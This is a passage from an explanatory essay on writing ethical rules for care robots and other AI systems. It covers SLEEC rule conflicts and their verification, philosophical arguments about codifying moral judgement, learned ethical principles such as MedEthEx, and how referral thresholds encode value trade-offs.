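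- Unless the patient is asleep, in which case it wakes them gently.
- Unless the patient is in REM sleep, in which case it lets them sleep and informs a nurse.
- Unless the patient is at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), in which case it alerts a nurse.

Suppose a patient is awake and at risk of hypoglycaemia. If the last true defeater determines the action, the robot alerts a nurse. Under the nested reading, the robot doesn't check the defeater about blood sugar because the one about sleep is false, so it only reminds the patient to eat. This rule would not raise an alarm, though the robot's general health monitoring still might.

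A nurse reviewing that list would probably expect the alert. Even specialists mix the readings. In *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems*, Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026) write that the active defeater is the last one whose condition holds, but their formula also requires all the earlier conditions to hold. A team can avoid this misunderstanding by giving an emergency such as hypoglycaemia its own rule.

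### A smoke alarm after a refusal

Each of ALMI's rules looks reasonable by itself, but the robot can't always obey both R2 and R3. Suppose the user falls and refuses an ambulance. R3 then forbids the robot to call for four minutes. If the smoke alarm goes off one minute after the fall, R2 requires a call within the next two minutes, before R3's ban ends.

More generally, if the alarm sounds *t* minutes after the fall, the call is due by minute *t* + 2. The rules conflict whenever *t* + 2 is less than 4, which means for any alarm in the first two minutes. An alarm after two and a half minutes causes no conflict, because the robot can wait for the ban to end at minute four and still call before its deadline at four and a half. (Calinescu and colleagues set the ban at four minutes in their list of rules but describe it as three minutes when they discuss the conflict. A three-minute ban would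 conflict with any alarm in the first minute.)

They suggest shortening the ban to one minute. The robot could then respond to an alarm at minute one by calling at any time up to minute three. This solves the logical problem but also changes the rule's ethical judgement. A person who refuses an ambulance is now protected for only one minute, after which R3 neither requires nor forbids a call. A ban in this language always needs a time limit, since otherwise it would disable the action permanently.

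The shorter ban does not remove every conflict either. Suppose the smoke alarm sounds and, 90 seconds later, the user falls and refuses help before the robot has called. R2 requires a call within the next 30 seconds, but R3 forbids one for the next 60. A robot that always called as soon as it heard the alarm would avoid this, but R2 allows it two minutes. When Calinescu and colleagues describe how the robot would apply the rules, they give the smoke alarm priority over the ban, which resolves this conflict. It would be safer to write this priority into R3, so that anyone who reviews the rule can see it. The robot would then need a measure of whether there is a fire, because defeaters can only refer to measures, and the smoke alarm is an event.

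### A person who cannot answer

R3 has another fault. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot never calls for help for them. Calinescu and colleagues fix this by limiting the ban to people who can respond. The new rule, R3′, also includes the shorter ban. When the robot detects a person on the floor, it must call for help within four minutes, unless the person responds but does not assent, in which case it must not call for help for one minute.

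| The person on the floor | Original R3 | Repaired R3′ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responds and agrees to a call | Call within 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |
| Responds but does not agree | Do not call for 4 minutes | Do not call for 1 minute |
| Does not respond | Do not call for 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |

The repair needs a new measure, `userResponsive`. Calinescu and colleagues propose that the robot ask "Are you okay?" and use deep-learning software to check for a response. The team therefore has to return to the list of capabilities, because the rule would be impossible to apply if the robot could not tell whether somebody was responding.

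Somebody also has to define what counts as a response. A person who has had a stroke may groan or move an arm without being able to speak. If the software counts this as a response, the robot will treat the person as not having agreed to a call. It will then wait a minute, after which no rule requires it to call, so the original fault would return for a smaller group of people. Counting only intelligible speech would help them, but the robot would then call an ambulance for a deaf user who had shaken their head.

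### Four kinds of fault

Researchers have given names to the main ways in which a set of rules can go wrong:

| Fault | Definition | Example for ALMI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conflict | In some situation, the robot cannot obey all the rules that apply | The smoke alarm sounds one minute after the user refuses a call |
| Redundancy | A rule forbids nothing that the other rules allow | Somebody adds a rule to call within five minutes of a smoke alarm, although R2 already requires a call within two |
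| Insufficiency | The robot can obey every rule and still do something that people wanted to prevent | R3 loses its ban and only removes the duty to call when nobody assents, so the robot may leave an unconscious person on the floor |
| Over-restrictiveness | The robot cannot do something it is there to do without breaking a rule | The original R3 prevents the robot from ever calling for an unconscious person |

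*LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) divides conflicts further. A conflict is situational if it arises only in some circumstances, as with ALMI's smoke alarm. It is vacuous if triggering a rule always leads to a violation, so the robot can never follow that rule.

There are two main ways to find these faults automatically. Yaman and colleagues translate each rule into a process, a mathematical description of which events may happen and when. They run the processes for two rules side by side and search for a point where any event would break one of the rules. In one example, a firefighting drone must fly home within a minute if its battery is critically low, but must not fly home for five minutes after sounding its alarm, possibly because its operators are standing where it would land. Their tool finds a sequence in which the battery runs low, the alarm sounds 13 seconds later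 and, after another 47 seconds, the drone has no permissible action left.

The other approach examines the whole set of rules at once. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) turns the rules into logical formulas and uses a solver to look for a sequence of events that satisfies them all. To test whether a rule is redundant, the solver looks for a sequence that breaks that rule but obeys all the others. If there is none, the other rules already imply it. To test whether the rules are insufficient, the solver looks for a sequence that obeys every rule but still contains something people have listed as a concern. To test whether they are too restrictive, it looks for a sequence that obeys every rule and achieves a stated purpose, and reports a fault if it fails to find one.

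Teams need to deal with conflicts between rules before they test for insufficiency or over-restrictiveness. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) explains that the other checks leave out situations in which rules conflict. In ALMI's case, no sequence with an alarm one minute after a refusal can obey both R2 and R3. A solver that considers only sequences obeying every rule would skip these cases and could miss harm that occurs in them.

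Such faults seem to be common. Feng and colleagues report 62 faults in 233 rules, written for nine systems by eight people, including an ethicist, a lawyer and a psychologist. Kolyakov and colleagues report 40 for what appears to be the same exercise. That is roughly one fault for every four rules by the first count, or every six by the second. Some conflicts arise because people have different priorities, but one person can also create them. For example, someone might want a dressing robot to protect patients' privacy and also to respect the wishes of claustrophobic patients, who may insist on open curtains.

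People then have to understand the tool's report well enough to fix the rules. Early reports listed the value of every measure at every moment, which overwhelmed users. Kolyakov and colleagues shortened these lists and had a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor try both the old and new versions. For ALMI's smoke alarm conflict, the old report showed 15 measures and the new one showed only the three that the participants needed. All four worked faster with the new version. But each used the two versions on different cases, and the new one also autocompleted rules as they typed, so we can't tell from this small trial how much the shorter reports helped.

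Computing power is not a serious limit for now. Troquard and colleagues prove that working out what a set of rules requires can be extremely slow in the worst case. But Yaman and colleagues expect a robot to have tens of rules at most, with few defeaters each, and tools can handle sets of that size.

### A design that calls too late

Once the rules are consistent, engineers can check that the robot's design follows them before building it. They draw its control software as a diagram of states, such as "fetching ingredients", and the events that move the robot from one state to another. A tool translates the diagram and the rule into the same mathematical language, in which an event called "tock" marks each unit of time (a minute for ALMI). A program called a model checker then goes through every sequence of events that the design can produce and compares it with what the rule allows, ignoring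 events that the rule does not mention. If the checker finds a forbidden sequence, it prints that sequence as a counterexample.

Calinescu and colleagues check R3 against the design in which ALMI finishes its current task before it deals with an emergency. The tool produces this counterexample:

| Minutes from the fall | Events |
| --- | --- |
| −1 | It is mealtime. The robot checks that the user is not busy and tells them about the meal. |
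| 0 | The robot is fetching ingredients when it detects the user on the floor. |
| 3 | The robot stops fetching ingredients. |
| 5 | The user agrees to a call, and the robot calls emergency support. |

In the counterexample, the call comes after five tocks, but R3 allows only four minutes. The robot spent three minutes fetching ingredients and needed two more before it had the user's agreement and could call. It would have met the deadline if it had stopped fetching after two minutes, and by a wide margin if it had stopped at once.

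Someone testing a real robot could easily miss this problem, because the call would be on time if they staged the fall while the robot was idle or had almost finished fetching the ingredients. The model checker goes through every sequence that the model allows, including a fall early in the task.

A counterexample shows that the design and the rule conflict, but people still have to decide which is at fault. In ALMI's case, it is clearly the design. The case of Yaman and colleagues' drone is less clear. Their tool finds a case in which the drone sounds its alarm because somebody is nearby, then detects that its battery is critically low and flies home, which the five-minute ban forbids. Changing the design to obey the ban could leave a drone with a failing battery in the air near people, so most engineers would probably change the rule.

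The check can also become too large, because each additional state or measure multiplies the number of combinations. Yaman and colleagues warn that the model checker they use is not optimised for models that include time. It also needs a finite list of values for every measure. They give a range of 0 to 35 as an example, but one of their drone rules has an exception for temperatures above 35 degrees. If engineers used that range for temperature, the model checker would never test the exception.

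### Enforcing rules while the robot runs

A finished robot may still differ from its model, and its rules may change after it goes into use. To address this, De Sanctis and colleagues published SLEEC@run.time in April 2026. It is a separate layer of software that monitors the robot and intervenes when a rule applies. They intend it for any field and demonstrate it with the rehabilitation robot, which has nine rules about training sessions, meals and requests for patients' data.

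The layer has three main parts:

- The monitor turns sensor readings into the conditions that appear in the rules. A room temperature of 26°C or more, for example, becomes "the room is too warm".
- The enforcer passes these conditions to a running model of the rules, which works out what the robot has to do.
- The executor translates this into tasks. The robot's own software carries them out, and they take precedence over whatever it had planned.

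The model of the rules is separate from the robot's other software, so developers can replace the model while the robot is running. For example, a rehabilitation centre could add a rule about visitors without reprogramming how the robot moves or speaks. The model can also contain statements that must always hold, such as "the robot never has a duty to open and close the same door at the same time".

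The researchers interviewed four academics to check the rules, revising them as they went. One academic pointed out that a patient might want privacy when the room is too warm, so under the new version of the first rule, the robot asks for permission to keep the door open in that case. Another change came from a disagreement about the rule against sharing a patient's data without consent. Two academics saw the rule as protecting autonomy, while another considered it a legal requirement, and the researchers adopted the legal interpretation.

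The four academics interviewed generally found the rules clear and correct, but this is fairly weak support because they all worked in computer science or related areas and had published on SLEEC rules themselves. The interviews included no nurses, dietitians or patients, the people most likely to know what goes wrong at mealtimes.

The researchers then tested the software in 750 cases, each with a random combination of conditions. The robot's required actions matched the expected ones in every case. The robot received its instructions an average of 76.1 milliseconds after conditions changed, and the longest delay was 104 milliseconds. Working through the rules took only 1.68 milliseconds of the average delay, and communication and other processing took the rest. These delays are negligible for a robot that has minutes to call an ambulance.

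In tests with up to 60 rules and 1,200 clauses, processing time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, so doubling the clauses would take about four times as long. A set of about 300 clauses still took less than 300 milliseconds. The largest published set that the researchers compared had 39 rules, and a set of similar size took 15 milliseconds on average.

The 750 cases that De Sanctis and colleagues tested support the claim that their software correctly works out what the rules require, but not their broader conclusion that it effectively enforces ethical principles. They calculated the expected action in each case from the same rules, so a bad rule would have passed the test. Under one rule, when a patient stops exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute. If the patient did fewer repetitions than planned, it encourages them. If it has already encouraged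 them, it asks what they would like to do, and if the exercises have also caused a physical problem, it stops the session and alerts a nurse.

Under the nested reading, a patient who completed every repetition but strained a knee would not trigger any of these exceptions, so the correct result in the test would be to show the next exercise. The researchers chose this order to avoid interrupting sessions unnecessarily, and they leave severe physical problems to the robot's main program. A physiotherapist might still object that a patient who strains a knee while finishing the set needs a nurse as much as one who gives up halfway.

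In the tests, the researchers also fed in simulated conditions instead of using the robot's sensors, and they chose a simple robot partly so that its own perception would not interfere. They also tried the exercise rule on ARI, a humanoid robot, and it took the right actions. But the ARI prototype does not yet implement time limits, which ALMI's emergency rules depend on, so it could not enforce R2 or R3.

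### From the model to the kitchen floor

When a model checker approves ALMI's design, it proves that the design follows the rule for every value `humanAssents` can take, but not that the value is correct when a real person is lying on the floor. Calinescu and colleagues therefore claim too much when they call their approach the only way to ensure that an AI agent acts as a person following the same norms would.

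In the formal language, a robot can look up a measure at any time and get an immediate answer, which for `humanAssents` is either true or false. But a real user may mumble, change their mind or say "not yet", and the robot may be listening from the next room with the television on. If its speech recognition mistakes one refusal in 20 for a yes, one in 20 people who refuse an ambulance will get one anyway, even though the robot followed R3′ every time.

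The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the robot hears "yes" as "no", R3′ forbids it to call for a minute and then leaves it with no duty to call, while the user believes help is coming. Better speech recognition would make this rarer, and so would a better rule, such as one requiring the robot to repeat what it heard and ask again. The language also allows measures with more than two values, so developers could include "unclear" as a possible answer. The people writing the rule would then have to decide what the robot should do when the answer is unclear.

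Other measures are harder to sense than a spoken yes or no. Yaman and colleagues suggest that a robot could infer distress from a user's heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice. Under the curtain rule, the robot may open the curtains while the user is undressed if the user is distressed. If the software mistakes a grimace of effort for distress, the robot exposes someone who might have accepted its refusal to open them, and checking the rule won't reveal the mistake.

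Timing is another problem. Sensors take readings many times a second, while a person's consent may last for days or weeks, so somebody has to decide how long the robot may rely on an earlier answer. A user who agreed on Monday that the robot could always call for help may feel differently on Friday. Calinescu and colleagues suggest testing robots in detailed simulations of the robot and its surroundings, but they say researchers still need to connect such simulations formally to the rules. Even with that connection, the simulations would include only the kinds of unclear speech and changes of mind that the developers had thought of.

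People have to judge whether the rule was right in the first place. Townsend and colleagues accept that nobody can be sure of having found every defeater, and philosophers dispute whether any list of exceptions could be complete. The time limits are open to similar doubts. A model checker can prove that ALMI always calls within four minutes and never calls during the first minute after a refusal. But people need medical knowledge to decide whether four minutes is too long to leave somebody on the floor, and they have to make a judgement about autonomy to decide whether one minute is enough to respect a refusal.

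## Whether ethical judgement can be written down as rules

Townsend and colleagues took the term "defeater" from Jonathan Dancy, a philosopher who argues that moral judgement does not depend on principles. Dancy and other critics doubt that any list of defeaters could be complete. If the critics are right, a robot that follows written rules will sometimes do the wrong thing, however carefully its developers write them.

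### The argument against codification

The critics' argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Good ethical judgement responds to the features of the particular case.
2. What a feature counts for depends on which other features are present.
3. No finite list of exceptions captures all the ways in which features affect one another.
4. Therefore, every finite set of rules gives the wrong verdict in some possible case.

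Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. Philosophers call the second "holism about reasons", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates it with a joke. The fact that a remark is funny is usually a reason to make it. If the remark is also offensive, its humour may be no reason at all to make it, rather than a reason that something else outweighs. If the mood is too sombre, its humour may be a stronger reason than usual. Similarly, in care work, the fact that somebody would enjoy a cup of tea is normally a reason to offer one, but not when they have to fast before an operation.

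Holism alone doesn't rule out codification, because a rule can include the exception, as in "offer tea unless the user has to fast". The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise, and *Virtue and Reason* (McDowell 1979) is the best-known defence of it. McDowell follows Aristotle in thinking that the best generalisations about how to behave hold only for the most part. He argues that however subtle the people who write a code are, they will meet cases where applying it mechanically strikes them as wrong, and not necessarily because they have changed their minds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* also points out that exceptions have exceptions of their own.

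McDowell also considers how people learn. A teacher shows a pupil what to do in a few cases and talks about why, and the pupil can then handle new cases, even though nobody has stated a formula that covers them all. McDowell thinks the pupil's success is harder to explain if we suppose that the pupil has guessed a hidden formula.

This is a plausible picture of moral life, but it doesn't prove that no formula exists. Most people can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks, yet grammar may still follow rules. Some philosophers even draw the opposite conclusion, because they think a wise person could judge new cases reliably only if a finite number of considerations mattered and affected one another in regular ways.

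This dispute matters less than it seems to for someone writing a robot's rules, because a complete list that nobody can find is as useless as one that doesn't exist. Either way, the rules people write will probably be wrong in some cases. The argument doesn't establish how many such cases there are, or whether a particular robot will ever encounter them.

### Vehicles in the park

The words in a rule can also leave its scope unclear. In 1958, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The ban plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a toy car. Hart called the clear applications of a rule its core and the doubtful ones its penumbra, and later described rules as having an "open texture". Judges have to use their discretion in the penumbra.

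*A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's reply to the example of a rule banning vehicles from a park. Fuller imagined patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. Fuller concluded that nobody can apply a rule without knowing its purpose.

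A care robot's rule to call an ambulance for "a person on the floor" has both problems. Someone who has slid halfway off the sofa is in the penumbra, where it is unclear whether the rule applies, and a better definition would help. Someone stretching on an exercise mat is definitely on the floor but doesn't need an ambulance, so the rule needs an exception.

A judge who thinks a rule gives an absurd result may be able to set it aside. Schauer (2011), in *On the Open Texture of Law*, argues that Hart was wrong to believe that the open texture of law made all legal rules open to such exceptions. In Schauer's view, whether officials may depart from a clear rule depends on how a legal system treats its rules. Developers decide this for robots, and a robot that only follows written rules cannot depart from them unless somebody has written down when it may.

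### Why imperfect rules may still be worth having

Some critics go further than saying that rules will sometimes be wrong. The philosopher David McNaughton calls moral principles "at best useless and at worst a hindrance". The fact that rules will sometimes be wrong supports this stronger claim only if some available alternative would do the same job better.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between using a principle to explain why actions are right and using it to guide people who have to act. For example, "buy low and sell high" explains success on the stock market but is hopeless as advice, whereas "have a diversified portfolio" is useful. A rule for a care robot only has to be a good guide. Even if the argument against codification is sound, it doesn't settle whether such a rule would work better than case-by-case judgement.

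In some fields, rules can outperform expert judgement. A meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues (2000) covered 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about people with predictions from a formula. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. These studies could check each prediction against what later happened, such as whether a patient recovered. Ethical judgements can't be checked this way, so the result is only a reason not to assume that expert judgement must be better than rules.

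A robot alone with its user at night also can't rely on a nurse's judgement. The realistic alternative to written rules is a trained model that decides each case without them. Language models can respond to features of a case that nobody listed, which makes them a more serious alternative to rules than any machine was when McDowell wrote, but their mistakes are harder to foresee than those of written rules.

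Schauer has made the best-known case for following rules that are sometimes wrong. For Schauer, a rule is an entrenched generalisation, which people follow even where it fails. DeCew, reviewing Schauer's book *Playing by the Rules*, gives the example of a minimum drinking age of 21. Some people over 21 cannot drink responsibly, and presumably some younger people can. A barman who judged each customer individually could in theory do better than the rule, but real barmen misjudge people, and some customers lie.

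The same reasoning applies to a robot. Suppose that a rule about falls gives the wrong result in 20 of 1,000 cases. A robot that could depart from the rule might correct 15 of these errors but make 40 new ones where the rule would have been right, leaving 45 errors in total. If it made only 10 new errors, the total would be 15, which is fewer than under the rule. Which design is better therefore depends on how well the robot can recognise exceptions and how serious each kind of error is.

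Rules also make behaviour easier to predict. A daughter who knows that the robot always calls for help when her father doesn't respond can plan around it. Dancy replies that we can rely on decent people to do the right thing without knowing their principles. But in a review of Dancy's book *Ethics without Principles*, Chappell (2005) finds it easier to predict what follows from a set of principles than from reasons that may favour an act in one case and count against it in another. This advantage shrinks as rules gain exceptions, because each exception may correct an error but also makes the rule harder for the daughter to remember.

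Settling a rule early also limits special pleading, where people interpret their duties to suit themselves. Chappell compares a principle to saying "end of story". Robots have no obvious motive for special pleading, but the company that pays for each emergency call does. If it has published its rule, it cannot quietly start treating falls as less urgent to save money.

### A narrow field and a person to ask

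McDowell was writing about all the predicaments of life, but a robot that opens curtains and fetches ingredients faces far fewer choices. If it has 15 true-or-false measures, it can distinguish 2¹⁵, or 32,768, situations. Its developers could in principle choose a response for each one, so a finite set of rules can cover every situation the robot can distinguish.

This is a strong reply, but it shifts the problem to what the robot can detect. Many different human situations produce the same 15 readings. A user who refuses help because they value their independence may sound exactly like one who refuses because a relative has threatened them. Until the robot can detect the difference, no exception can separate the two cases, and the developers can only choose the response that works best across all the situations it cannot tell apart.

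A narrow task can still arise in a wide range of circumstances. Helping someone to dress involves only a few actions, but the person may be grieving, drunk or getting ready for a funeral. The reply works best where the surroundings are controlled as well as the task, as in a laboratory or a hospital pharmacy.

Another response is to add a rule that the robot must stop and ask a person when the other rules don't fit the case. The robot then resembles an official who passes Hart's doubtful cases to a judge. Nobody has to list every exception in advance, and an unusual case causes a delay instead of a wrong decision.

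To follow this rule, the robot has to detect that a case is unusual. It might do so when a user is halfway off the sofa, because its software cannot tell whether they are on the floor. But a badly written rule can apply without any sign of doubt. Fuller's truck is clearly a vehicle, and an unconscious user who cannot assent clearly meets the conditions of the care robot's original rule. Developers can avoid part of this problem by listing actions that always need a person's approval, such as sharing medical records. For those actions, the robot doesn't have to detect that a case is unusual before it asks.

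Waiting also has consequences. Asking a carer before opening the curtains does little harm, but if a robot asks before calling an ambulance and the carer is asleep, someone could die. People who are asked too often also learn to approve requests without reading them. Stopping to ask is therefore a good rule when delay does little harm and somebody competent is available. For emergencies, developers still have to decide what the robot does when nobody answers.

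### Specifying norms and weighing duties

The philosopher Henry Richardson instead proposed, in *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems* (1990), that people can resolve a conflict between two norms by making one of them more specific, adding who, when, how or why. For example, "respect patients' refusals" may conflict with "protect patients from serious harm" when a confused patient refuses treatment. Narrowing the first norm to "respect the refusals of patients who understand what they are refusing" removes the conflict in this case. Whatever satisfies the narrower norm must still satisfy the original, so people cannot just replace a norm they dislike. They justify the change by showing that it fits with their other commitments.

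Someone using Richardson's method has to choose which norm to narrow, and may do so by privately weighing one against the other. The method still produces a stated reason that others can examine. It also doesn't need a complete list of exceptions, because norms can hold for the most part and stay open to further specification. Richardson could therefore accept the third premise without giving up on norms.

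Townsend and colleagues base their method on Richardson's work, and stress that applying principles is never mechanical and always involves judgement. This is true of the people who write the rules, but the robot does apply them mechanically. A doctor can refine a norm on the spot when it does not fit a case, whereas the robot acts on the latest version its developers installed.

W. D. Ross, whose list of duties Townsend and colleagues use, would reject the second premise, at least for basic duties. He thought a promise always gives someone a reason to keep it, even when another duty outweighs that reason. Someone who misses a promised meeting with a friend to help an accident victim has done the right thing, but still has a reason to make it up to the friend. If Ross is right, a fairly short list can cover the considerations that matter and whether each counts for or against an action.

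Dancy denies even this, and a promise to help with a robbery, for example, does seem to count for nothing. But the larger difficulty for engineers is that Ross did not think anyone could write principles without exceptions for what to do overall. A developer can use the list as a reminder to consider both harm and autonomy, but it doesn't specify what a robot should do when they conflict.

### Learning a principle from judged cases

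Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen tried to fill this gap by having a program learn from examples how to balance duties. Their prototype, MedEthEx (2006), advises on one dilemma: whether a health care worker should accept a competent adult's refusal of a recommended treatment or try again to change the patient's mind.

Three duties matter here: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. For each of the two options, a person scores how far it would satisfy or violate each duty, from +2 for the greatest satisfaction to −2 for the worst violation. In one of the researchers' examples, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would probably cure a life-threatening infection, because of an irrational fear of medicines. Scores for this case might look like this:

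| Duty | Accept the refusal | Try again | Advantage of trying again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid harm | −2 | +2 | +4 |
| Do good | −2 | +2 | +4 |
| Respect autonomy | +1 | −1 | −2 |

Trying again does better on two duties and worse on the third. Adding up the last column would favour trying again, but it would also do so for a patient who refused because of a lifelong religious belief. Accepting that refusal might score +2 for autonomy, which would only change the last figure from −2 to −3. Ethicists would generally say that the worker should accept the religious refusal.

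MedEthEx therefore looks for conditions on the differences instead of a total. Its learning program starts with a very general rule and narrows it until it no longer covers any example where ethicists preferred the other option. It then adds alternative conditions until every example fits. Under the resulting rule, the worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause any harm or mean losing a large benefit.

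For patients whose refusal is not fully autonomous, the rule gives these verdicts:

| Harm from accepting | Little or no benefit lost | Some benefit lost | Large benefit lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Accept | Accept | Try again |
| Some | Try again | Try again | Try again |
| Severe | Try again | Try again | Try again |

If the refusal is fully autonomous, the worker should accept it in all nine combinations. There are 18 cases in total. The researchers trained the program on only four, and reported that the rule gave the right answer, judged by the consensus of ethicists, in the other 14.

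Learning a sensible rule from four examples is impressive, but the researchers had already made most of the ethical decisions by choosing the duties, the scale and the two options. That left the program a very small space to search. The 14 remaining cases were combinations of scores rather than real patients. Somebody also has to decide whether a real patient's refusal is fully autonomous, and in the antibiotic example the patient's life may depend on that score.

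The argument against codification also applies to learned rules. Unlike McDowell's pupil, who learned from examples without acquiring a formula, MedEthEx turns its examples into one. Suppose a patient with infectious tuberculosis refuses treatment after careful thought. The rule requires accepting the refusal, because none of the scores includes the danger to other people. More examples of the same kind would not fix this, since the program cannot learn to consider something it has no way to represent.

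The Andersons' later system, GenEth, partly addresses this. An ethicist describes cases to it, adding new features and duties as needed. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the system reports the contradiction, and the ethicist has to correct a judgement or find the feature that distinguishes the cases. GenEth covers several kinds of decision, including medication reminders and assisted driving. To test its principles, the researchers asked five ethicists 28 questions each, and their answers matched the system's in 123 of 140 cases (88%). One of the five was the project's own ethicist, and 28 questions are not many to cover several fields.

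Meier, Hein and colleagues, in *METHAD*, describe a single system meant to advise on a wider range of moral dilemmas in medical institutions. Meier and Hein (2023), in *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making*, explain that it uses fuzzy cognitive maps, networks in which each factor strengthens or weakens others by a certain amount. Such a network can let one factor change the effect of another, so it fits the second premise better than a fixed score for each duty does. However, it is harder for a doctor to read than MedEthEx's rule, which fits in one sentence.

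### What medicine has that AI lacks

Even a good set of principles needs people and institutions to make it work. Many AI guidelines resemble the four classic principles of medicine, but Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that AI lacks four things that help those principles work in medicine: common aims and duties to the people served, a professional history, proven methods for putting principles into practice, and strong accountability. This argument is about AI development in general, and a system built for one part of medicine may be able to borrow some of these things from the medical profession.

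Doctors disagree about what health is, but they share the aim of promoting it. Their fiduciary duties also require them to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, and companies owe their main duties to shareholders. A hospital triage assistant can be designed to promote health, since it has obvious patients and works alongside clinicians who still have their own duties to those patients. But the company that sells it does not take on those duties, and its interests may still diverge from the hospital's if the hospital wants longer, safer assessments and the company is paid per patient.

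Developers can more easily borrow a profession's history. The American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, was paternalistic, and later versions gave more weight to patients' autonomy. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the atrocities of Nazi doctors. Doctors learned from such failures what principles like autonomy require in practice, and developers of medical systems don't have to learn those lessons again. MedEthEx already takes its duties from medical ethics. But medicine's history mostly concerns mistakes by people, so it offers less guidance on a faulty rule that hundreds of hospitals install on the same day.

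Medicine has methods for applying its principles, including ethics committees, review boards and precedents. Principles for AI rely on vague words such as "fairness" and "dignity", which people can agree on while meaning different things. Mittelstadt argues that each step from such a word to a technical requirement needs its own justification, because agreeing on the principle doesn't mean agreeing on the details. In 2019, methods for building values into technology came mostly from universities, and they brought values into discussions without showing how to put them into a design. SLEEC rules do connect a norm to a robot's design, but the examples so far are small and largely academic, so the rules are not yet the proven methods Mittelstadt had in mind.

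A hospital's ethics committee could help by reviewing a system's rules and supplying difficult past cases to test them on. This would be a new kind of work for many committees. When members advise on one patient, they can ask about that patient's family, history and wishes, but a rule has to work for patients they will never meet.

Accountability is the hardest part of medical ethics to carry over to AI. A negligent doctor can face a malpractice claim or lose their licence, but a software engineer expelled from a professional body can usually carry on working. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis which found that codes of conduct made no discernible difference to unethical behaviour unless organisations embedded and enforced them. Mittelstadt suggests licensing the developers of high-risk systems. The EU's AI Act has since imposed legal requirements on companies that provide such systems, but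 it doesn't license individual developers.

Doctors and hospitals remain accountable when they use AI, so patients keep some protection when a specialised medical system is used. But the wrong person may be blamed. A nurse who follows a bad recommendation is easy to identify and can lose their licence, even though the error may have been caused by a decision made by a team of developers in another country. Mittelstadt notes that problems in such systems can rarely be traced to one person or action. A hospital can reduce the risk of blaming the wrong person by recording who approved each rule and by making the supplier contractually responsible for specified faults.

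## Trade-offs set by numbers: thresholds, weights and rankings

A hospital that records who approved each of a system's rules should also record who chose its numbers, even when they look like technical settings. If a symptom checker sends people to hospital at a 2% chance of an emergency instead of a 9% chance, more people with indigestion will spend the night in an emergency department, but fewer people with heart attacks will be left at home.

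### When to refer a patient

Suppose a symptom checker can estimate the probability *p* that a user has an emergency. It must either refer the user to hospital or not, and either choice may be a mistake. Let C_false measure how bad a needless referral is, and C_miss how bad a missed emergency is. Both include every kind of harm, such as pain, fear, lost money or the use of a bed that somebody else needed.

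If the system refers the user, the referral is needless with probability 1 − *p*, so the average cost over many such users is (1 − *p*) × C_false. If it doesn't refer them, the average cost is *p* × C_miss. Referring is better when (1 − *p*) × C_false is less than *p* × C_miss, which rearranges to:

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The referral threshold depends only on how much worse a missed emergency is than a needless referral. If it is 10 times worse, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. If it is 50 times worse, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. A user with a 5% chance of an emergency would stay at home under the first ratio and go to hospital under the second. Referring 100 such users would find about five emergencies and send about 95 people to hospital needlessly. Medical data can supply those two figures, but somebody has to judge whether finding the five emergencies justifies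 the 95 needless referrals.

By the same formula, a team that picks a threshold *t* has in effect decided that a miss is (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a needless referral, whether or not anyone discussed it. A threshold of 5% implies a ratio of 19. A team that minimises the total number of errors is using a threshold of 50%, because it counts both kinds of error equally. Its system would tell someone with a 40% chance of a heart attack to stay at home, a rule that hardly anyone would defend if it were stated openly.

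The formula assumes that the system's probabilities are accurate and that every needless referral does the same amount of harm. If the system estimates a 1% risk when the true figure is 4%, it will miss emergencies at a threshold of 2%. Engineers can check its estimates against past patients' outcomes. The harm of a needless referral also varies, since one more patient does much more harm when ambulances are queuing outside than when the waiting room is empty. A health service might reasonably raise the threshold on a busy night, but it should know that this means accepting more missed emergencies.

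### Ranking a car's rules

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the objectives a self-driving car has to balance as an enormous set that comes from law, ethics and local culture, and is often conflicting or ambiguous. It proposes a "rulebook", which the researchers used on cars developed by the company nuTonomy. Each rule measures how badly an outcome violates a requirement, with zero meaning no violation. Developers rank the rules by priority but can leave some unranked relative to each other.

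To compare two outcomes *x* and *y*, write *r*(*x*) for the amount by which *x* violates rule *r*. Outcome *x* is at least as good as *y* if, for every rule *r*, one of these conditions holds:

- *r*(*x*) ≤ *r*(*y*), so *x* does no worse on that rule; or
- there is a higher-ranked rule *r*′ with *r*′(*x*) < *r*′(*y*), so *x* does better on something more important.

Here is an invented example. A car comes up behind a slow cyclist on a narrow road. Its top rule is to hit nobody. Below this come two rules with no ranking between them, to stay in its lane and to leave the cyclist plenty of room. The lowest rule is to keep moving at a normal speed. A 1 marks a violation:

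| Option | Hit nobody | Stay in lane | Leave room | Keep moving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass wide, over the centre line | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass close, inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wait behind the cyclist | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

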